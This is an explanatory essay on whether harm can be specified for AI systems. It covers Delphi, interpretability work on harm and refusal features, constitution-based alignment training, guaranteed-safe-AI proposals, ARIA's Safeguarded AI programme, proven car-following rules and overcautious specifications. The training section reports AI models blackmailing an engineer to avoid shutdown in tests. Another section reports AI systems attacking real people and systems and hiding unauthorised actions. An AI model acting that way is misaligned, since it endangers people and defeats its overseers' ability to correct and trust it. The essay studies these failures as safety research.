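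Easier formalisation could still help with definitions. Hanks and McDermott had to work through the models of a four-axiom theory by hand to discover that the gun might unload itself. Agents could derive what a proposed definition of harm implies for thousands of cases and pass the odd ones to people, who are better at judging cases than at writing axioms. That would answer much of McDermott's complaint that nobody could test axioms without running them. But if another language model also makes the judgments, that model's learned idea of harm replaces the formal definition as the standard.

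### Killing a bear to please your child

Perhaps a learned sense of harm is good enough by itself. The Allen Institute for AI tried something like this with Delphi, a model it released in 2021. It trained Delphi on about 1.7 million judgments people had made about everyday situations. A user types an action, and Delphi answers with a short verdict, such as "it's rude".

Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong. Nobody had written a rule about bears or an exception for children in danger. Someone writing rules with McCarthy's abnormality predicate would have had to foresee each of these variations. Human raters agreed with about 92% of Delphi's judgments on new examples.

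Once Delphi was open to the public, users found that it would approve of genocide if it made everybody happy. Presumably making everybody happy had been paired with approval so often in the training examples that it outweighed the rest of the sentence. Critics also asked whose morality Delphi had learned, since the judgments it was trained on came largely from paid workers in the United States. Those workers had in effect set Delphi's defaults, though nobody had written them down.

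That phrase wouldn't fool a current model. Such models have learned a broader notion of harm, and researchers have begun to find parts of it inside them. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and it answered them all correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to use the answer to cause harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%.

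They traced the change to features of the network that respond to signs of harm and interact with a feature connected with refusing. Together, these features drew the model's attention away from the correct option. When the researchers suppressed the refusal feature, accuracy went back up to 93%. They describe the work as preliminary, but it suggests that a model can have something that functions as a concept of harm, and that affects what it does, without anyone having defined it. Finding the feature doesn't show where the concept's boundaries lie, however, so one would still have to try cases to find them.

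### Rules in plain English

AI companies now describe in ordinary language what they want from their models. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from Claude and which it uses in training. Anthropic expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default, because so much of Claude's training text comes from people.

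A language model can reason from plain English, which Cyc could not do even with the English comments in its own entries. The writer of a rule can therefore say "harm" and rely on the model to interpret the word roughly as people do, including most of the exceptions that nobody thought to mention. This removes much of the labour that defeated the ontologists and solves part of the qualification problem.

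Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) stresses that the document sets out the company's reasons as well as its intentions. Giving reasons is consistent with Lon Fuller's argument against Hart that we must know the purpose of a rule banning vehicles from a park before we can decide whether it applies to a truck mounted on a pedestal as a war memorial.

The British Nationality Act also left phrases such as "good character" to judgment, but officials made those judgments and a court could overrule them. Under Claude's constitution, the model does much of the judging. The constitution also differs from a set of axioms, because Claude's behaviour can't be deduced from its sentences and the facts of a case. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may depart from the document, and it takes experiments to find out how far.

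### Training that carries over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments of this sort at Anthropic. Earlier tests had put models into invented dilemmas as *agents*, able to take actions such as sending emails. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude 4 was among those that misbehaved. Nearly all of its harmlessness training had consisted of ordinary chat, and the researchers think that what it learned there did not carry over to situations in which it could act.

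They first trained a model on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the tests, in which the assistant behaved well. Its rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used responses in which the assistant also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1%. But training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not improve the model's results on broader audits, so the tests became less useful as a warning of a problem that mostly remained.

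Training data that looked less like the tests worked better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the model never has to act. The model did as well on the tests after training on one twenty-eighth as much text, and it did better on the broader audit. Most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

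Documents about the constitution, together with stories about AI systems that behave admirably, also cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

The egg problem was similar, in that one theory of force and strength covered more cases than separate axioms about particular bowls. Kutasov and colleagues also note that they can't list every situation in which a model might go wrong. McCarthy had the same difficulty with the rowboat, though he was writing axioms rather than training examples. Teaching a model reasons seems to partly solve this problem. Logicians never had a comparable way to make a program extend a principle to cases that its axioms did not cover.

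*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers more evidence that such improvements can spread. AI agents looked for training methods to reduce ten known kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Anthropic adds that such evaluations only approximate real-world misbehaviour, and that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

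### Training that does not

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic trained on invented dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it misbehaved much more often than later models trained on the broader material.

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, were still worried about alignment training. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that it "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions.

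Lindsey's statement is a judgment from experience, not a measurement, but it has a broader scope than the experiments. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with older and smaller models and a few kinds of dilemma, and they say they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss. Both accounts can be true. Good training carries over further than bad training, sometimes surprisingly far, but nobody can yet predict how far.

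A model's behavior can also depend on small details such as what it is called, which wouldn't normally affect a person's values. In one invented dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to misbehave when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models also gave different answers depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think.

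MYCIN recommended tetracycline for a dying patient because its ontology did not include death. Language models seldom fail for that reason, and their answers to everyday questions mostly hold up just outside the cases their builders had in mind. Their remaining failures are harder to predict. A reader of MYCIN's rules could see that death was missing and work out which questions would go wrong, but no one can tell by reading a language model's weights that changing a name will affect its answer.

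Repairs are less certain too. When Cyc gave a bad answer, its builders could trace the reasoning back to the axiom that caused it. Language models often write out their reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing it out, so what it does write may reveal less. Researchers who find a fault can retrain the model, but they then have to repeat their tests because retraining may have changed other answers.

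## Safety specifications that do not need a full definition of harm

Some researchers want mathematical guarantees for AI because a proof can cover cases that nobody has tested. The fullest statement of their plan is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by 17 researchers led by David Dalrymple and Joar Skalse. Its appendix uses a causal definition of harm that one of them, Joseph Halpern, had helped to write. But a specification can prevent harm without defining it, as long as it forbids every harmful action, and it may also forbid many harmless ones.

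### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Suppose an AI system proposes a plan for running a power grid. The world model describes what could happen if the operators carried it out, and the safety specification might require that no hospital loses power for more than a minute. A *verifier* looks for a proof that the plan satisfies the specification in the world model, or that the chance of violating it is below some limit. The operators use the plan only if the verifier finds a proof. Nobody has to understand how the AI system came up with the plan, because the proof is about the plan itself.

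The world model can leave out a great deal, but it should include every effect that matters to the specification. Engineers already write such models by hand for aircraft controllers. People are much harder to model, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that the model can allow for a range of actions a person might take, rather than try to predict the exact one. The verifier then has to show that the plan is safe for every action in that range.

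The model may still be wrong. If its chance of error at each step is at most ε, a plan proven safe for n steps is actually safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a million, this minimum is 99.9% for a thousand steps but only 37% for a million.

The paper ranks specifications by how much safety they would provide if they worked, from no specification (level 0) to one that captures everything people might want in every context (level 7). Level 2 is a plain-English text that an AI model interprets, much like Claude's constitution. At level 3, people write formal rules by hand for limited properties, such as a robot keeping clear of obstacles. Level 4 combines logic with neural networks, so a formula could forbid injuries while a trained network recognises them. At level 5, AI systems draft the parts of the specification and people check every part.

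Learning a specification from people's choices is harder than it sounds because the same choices usually fit several different sets of preferences, even with unlimited data. An easily measured substitute for harm may track harm well in ordinary conditions but stop doing so once a powerful system optimises for it. For example, a system that has to keep reported injuries low could discourage people from reporting them.

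The paper also discusses *conservative* conditions, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. Sometimes it helps to specify a whole system instead of its parts. For example, engineers can state that a car must not hit anything, even though nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

### From value to the absence of catastrophe

In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple proposes to specify the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water, instead of what people value. A system that met this specification wouldn't make the world good, but it would give people time to work on that harder problem. *Safety First* reports that he calls the underlying assumption the "Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis", which holds that people can make AI safe without first ensuring that it does positive good.

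Some details of Dalrymple's proposal are meant to stop a system from pursuing its specification to extremes. An AI system can nearly always make success a little more likely by gaining more power, so he would give it no credit for raising the probability of success above some level, such as 98%. He would also penalise plans that move the world away from what would have happened if no powerful AI had acted. This baseline serves as the default action that definitions of harm need, but he sets it once for everything. A commenter asked how he would measure the distance from it, since anything useful a system does will have side effects that spread indefinitely.

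Dalrymple acknowledges that the absence of a catastrophe is "still hard to specify". He thinks the difficulty is connecting human concepts to the physical processes that an AI system can affect, and he wants AI to do much of the work of formalising the science that links the two.

The same commenter described a catastrophe that science may not help with, in which AI systems become so persuasive that they leave everyone effectively insane. To recognise it, one would have to know which arguments mislead people, and that seems to require the account of human values that Dalrymple wanted to avoid. Dalrymple replied that the world model should assume very little about how people behave, so that a search for plans would not find propaganda. He conceded that somebody could misuse the system by adding a detailed model of how people respond to language.

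### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Dalrymple became the first director of a programme to develop these ideas at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funding body. The programme has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Its original aim was to show AI doing valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

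Much of that has changed. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said he had cancelled a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI because general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably gain the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to software tools for building models and proofs. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its focus to cybersecurity.

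Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, who is now a technical adviser. Ammann wrote in a May 2026 *Safeguarded AI* programme thesis that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. In mid-2026 ARIA was inviting some teams to build and verify security-critical software and others to attack it. One of Dalrymple's ideas for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections on which power grids and air traffic control rely.

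ARIA's stated reasons for the change were the speed of AI progress and the politics, so the change is weak evidence that formal specifications of harm can't work. But the new applications hardly need such a specification, because engineers can state exactly, for example, which messages a firewall should let through.

Ammann expects that, as AI takes over the proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme is funding research on how people can check these, and on how those affected should agree on acceptable risks. Some of the work would be familiar to Cyc's ontologists. For example, a team modelling drug supply chains interviewed more than 80 people who work in them.

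### A safe distance between two cars

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars, is a well-developed example of a specification that leaves harm undefined. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the self-driving technology company Mobileye, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*.

They doubted that test drives could establish safety. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and the researchers wanted self-driving cars to have one per billion. Testing for a billion hours at 30 miles an hour would cover 30 billion miles, and any change to the software would mean starting again. Even in a test that long, a system that has one fatal accident per billion hours on average has about a 37% chance of having none.

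Their rules interpret the legal duty to take "reasonable care". One rule is not to hit someone from behind. To make this precise, they calculated how far a car must stay behind another to be able to stop in time, whatever the car in front does within certain limits:

```
d_min = max{ 0,  v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f) }
```

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car might accelerate at up to a during that time, and afterwards it brakes at a rate of at least b_r. The front car brakes at a rate of at most b_f.

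Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response takes 1 second, and the limits are 3 m/s² for acceleration and 4 and 8 m/s² for the rear and front cars' braking. In the worst case:

- The rear car speeds up to 33 m/s while responding, and covers 30 + 1.5 = 31.5 metres.
- It then brakes to a stop over 33² / 8 ≈ 136.1 metres.
- The front car brakes to a stop over 30² / 16 ≈ 56.3 metres.

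The rear car therefore needs a gap of 31.5 + 136.1 − 56.3 ≈ 111.4 metres. Because the rear car brakes less sharply and stays faster than the front car until it stops, the gap is smallest at the end, so comparing the stopping points is enough.

Any shorter distance counts as "dangerous". When the distance becomes dangerous, the rear car must, after its response time, brake by at least 4 m/s² until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. It may not set off again while the distance is still dangerous.

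The proof that this works is by induction. A collision can happen only after a situation has become dangerous. When it becomes dangerous, the gap is just long enough for the rear car to stop, so each dangerous period ends without a collision, and the next one also starts from a safe distance. The rear car will therefore never hit the front car, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than 8 m/s².

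"Dangerous" in this sense is far from a definition of harm, since cars are often less than 111 metres apart and rarely crash. The rule is useful because, within the model, every rear-end collision comes after a dangerous distance, so its only errors are false alarms.

The researchers also chose their definitions to avoid conflicting demands. A car surrounded by others can work out the limit each one imposes and obey the strictest. If the rule also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

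### What the rule leaves out

Even this small subject produced counterexamples. Under the first version of the rule, the rear car was responsible whenever it hit the car in front. But if two cars are going slowly uphill and the front one rolls back into the other, most people would blame the front one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues added a separate definition for cars moving towards each other. They could fix the rule fairly easily because it depends only on positions, speeds and accelerations.

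The researchers aimed to prove only that a car following the rule would never cause an accident, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't prevent other cars from driving into it. They dealt with faulty sensors separately and left hardware failures and software bugs to existing engineering standards. The distance rule also doesn't cover other ways a car can do harm, such as blocking an ambulance.

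The part about following distances has since passed a stricter check. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used an automated theorem prover to prove that a car obeying the rule never hits the one in front, whatever accelerations the two cars choose within the limits. They then translated the model into Python code, with proofs that the translation kept it safe. Because the proof applies only while the cars behave as the model assumes, they also produced monitors that check this while the cars are moving.

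### What can anyone prove about the physical world?

A proof about a model of cars in a lane establishes much less than a proof about a real vehicle would. Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, points out that self-driving cars don't come with a proof that they won't crash, even though such a proof would be extremely valuable.

He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that a computer design used in the landing was free of bugs, but not that the rover would land safely. By one estimate, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission will fail, so removing all of its bugs would leave the other four-fifths.

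Dickson's strongest example is about machines that make DNA. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that a verifier could approve a DNA sequence only if the risk of harmful use was below some limit. Dickson argues that the only precise way to predict what a new virus will do is to simulate it in a human body for years. In 2022, researchers at the limit of the technology simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a simulation would also require data on their starting states.

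Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's authors, agreed that nobody can yet tell which sequences are harmful, but he thought the machine doesn't need to. It could make only sequences that carry a digital signature from an official body or a research committee, and erase its cryptographic keys if somebody tampered with it. He also replied, more generally, that engineers don't have to prove arbitrary systems safe, because they can design systems with a proof in mind.

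This is a good answer for DNA machines because "has a valid signature" is an exact condition and a committee still makes the hard judgement, much as officials still had to judge "good character" under the British Nationality Act. The proof would establish only that the machine makes nothing without a valid signature, so the machine would still make a dangerous sequence if the committee approved it.

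Omohundro's other main reply, that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary experience, is less convincing. The paper he co-wrote notes that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can derive from the laws of physics alone.

Dickson also asked how a buyer would know that a machine matches the one described in the proof and has no hidden defects or back doors. Ammann's thesis treats this as an open problem. Tamper-resistant hardware would help, but someone would still have to inspect the factory that makes it.

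Some of the disagreement is about how strong a guarantee has to be. Dickson mostly attacks the promise that a system will never fail, while *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also accepts an upper limit on the probability of failure as a guarantee. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but doubted that it would help much with modelling the world before it was superintelligent. AI has since formalised enormous mathematical proofs, but this is little evidence about its ability to model the world, because proofs in group theory don't depend on measurements of physical things such as cells.

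His example of misinformation is harder to answer than the one about DNA. A genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people, and a committee can't sign every sentence a chatbot writes.

### An argument that nobody can fully specify harm

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that a complete specification of harm is impossible for mathematical reasons, whatever the method. The argument uses information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. Let O be the correct answer to whether a case is harmful, and R the answer that a rule gives. The *entropy* H(O) is the uncertainty about O before anyone consults the rule. If half of all cases are harmful, it is 1 bit. The *mutual information* I(O; R) is how much of that uncertainty the rule removes on average. In this notation, Young's theorem is:

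```
I(O; R) < H(O)
```

A rule can't remove more uncertainty than there is (a standard result), so the left side is never greater than the right. The two sides are equal when the rule's answer always determines the correct answer. Young argues that they can't be equal because harm is external to the specification and so contains information that the specification lacks.

But being external isn't enough for the theorem to hold. Whether a number is even doesn't depend on any computer program, yet a program can always get it right by checking the last digit. The theorem needs "external" to mean that no specification can fully capture harm, which is what Young set out to prove. A later version in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) also relies on a theorem that processing data can't add information about its source, but that theorem alone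 doesn't rule out equality either. Young accepts that others could challenge the assumptions about external reference.

The conclusion may still be true, and open texture is a better reason to believe it. But an incomplete specification can be safe. Suppose that 50 out of 100 cases are harmful, and a rule blocks all of them along with 10 of the 50 harmless ones. It blocks 60 cases in total, of which five-sixths are harmful. For a blocked case, the remaining uncertainty is:

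```
−(5/6)·log₂(5/6) − (1/6)·log₂(1/6) ≈ 0.65 bits
```

The 40 cases the rule allows have no uncertainty, so the average uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 bits. The rule carries the other 1 − 0.39 = 0.61 bits. It is incomplete in Young's sense, although it misses no harmful cases.

Young proposes the ratio I(O; R) / H(O) as a measure of safety, with a lower ratio meaning a more dangerous system. Other rules for the same 100 cases show what is wrong with it:

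| Rule | Harmful cases allowed | Harmless cases blocked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block all harmful cases and a fifth of harmless ones | 0 | 10 | 0.61 |
| Allow all harmless cases and a fifth of harmful ones | 10 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Block everything | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Allow only the harmful cases | 50 | 50 | 1 |

The ratio treats both kinds of error alike, so the first two rules get the same score. The worst possible rule gets a perfect score, because anyone who knew what it did could reverse its answers to get the right ones.

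A defender of Young could reply that nobody can be sure that a real rule catches every harm. This is a serious but separate problem, and the theorem doesn't show that it is insoluble. Young recommends limiting a machine's speed, force and reach with hardware that works regardless of the machine's software, like a circuit breaker. Such limits are themselves specifications that err on the side of caution, though they suit robots better than systems that act by sending messages.

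### When caution becomes useless

A rule that blocks everything is safe but useless, and real rules can come close to that. Even at the following distance of 111 metres, a lane of 5-metre cars moving at 30 m/s could carry only about 930 cars an hour. If the rule had to allow for a front car that stops instantly, the distance would rise to 168 metres and the lane would carry about 630. If every car could be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², 43 metres would be enough and the lane would carry more than 2,200. The proof works with any of these numbers, so it gives no basis for choosing among them, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to make that choice.

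The rarer harm is, the more harmless actions a cautious rule blocks for each harm it prevents. If only one action in a thousand is harmful, a rule that blocks every harmful action and a fifth of the harmless ones will stop about 201 actions to prevent one harm. Long tasks are the most likely to be blocked. If a task takes ten harmless steps and each has an independent 20% chance of being blocked, only about 11% of such tasks will get through (0.8¹⁰). Customers might then prefer a less careful system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* warns that developers have an incentive to disregard costly safety measures.

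A cautious rule also needs a safe fallback. When a DNA synthesizer blocks a request, the worst result is usually a delay. A moving car can't just switch off, so it needs a backup system that can bring it to a safe stop. In medicine there may be no safe fallback, because withholding a treatment can also kill people.

### Old problems in the world model

A specification that leaves harm undefined still relies on a world model, which brings back some of the old difficulties. Suppose the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly. It decelerates faster than any brakes could manage, so the assumed limit of 8 m/s² is wrong. In the worst case, the car 111 metres behind is still doing about 21 m/s when it hits the wreck. The lorry, like a leak in McCarthy's rowboat, is an exception that the rule doesn't allow for.

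Somebody also has to decide which effects are relevant enough to include. In a discussion of *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a commenter asked whether a world model of a computer would have to contain every undiscovered software flaw. One solution is to verify the software as well, so that certain kinds of flaw can't exist. ARIA's new focus on cybersecurity may help, but engineers can't redesign people or ecosystems in the same way.

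Engineers have better ways of dealing with exceptions than logicians had in 1980. With circumscription, logicians assumed that nothing unexpected happens. Engineers can instead use a world model that allows a range of behaviour, and assume only that events stay within certain limits. They don't have to list the reasons a driver might brake, because a single limit on braking covers them all. Monitors can warn that the limits no longer hold, although the warning about the lorry would come very late. Engineers can also let a system run only briefly before verifying it again.

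These methods work best where people know the limits on what can happen. Brakes and tyres can stop a car only so fast, but nobody knows a comparable limit on how people respond to what they read. If the world model allows any response to a message, the verifier can't prove that any message is safe, but a model that allows only sensible responses leaves out manipulation.
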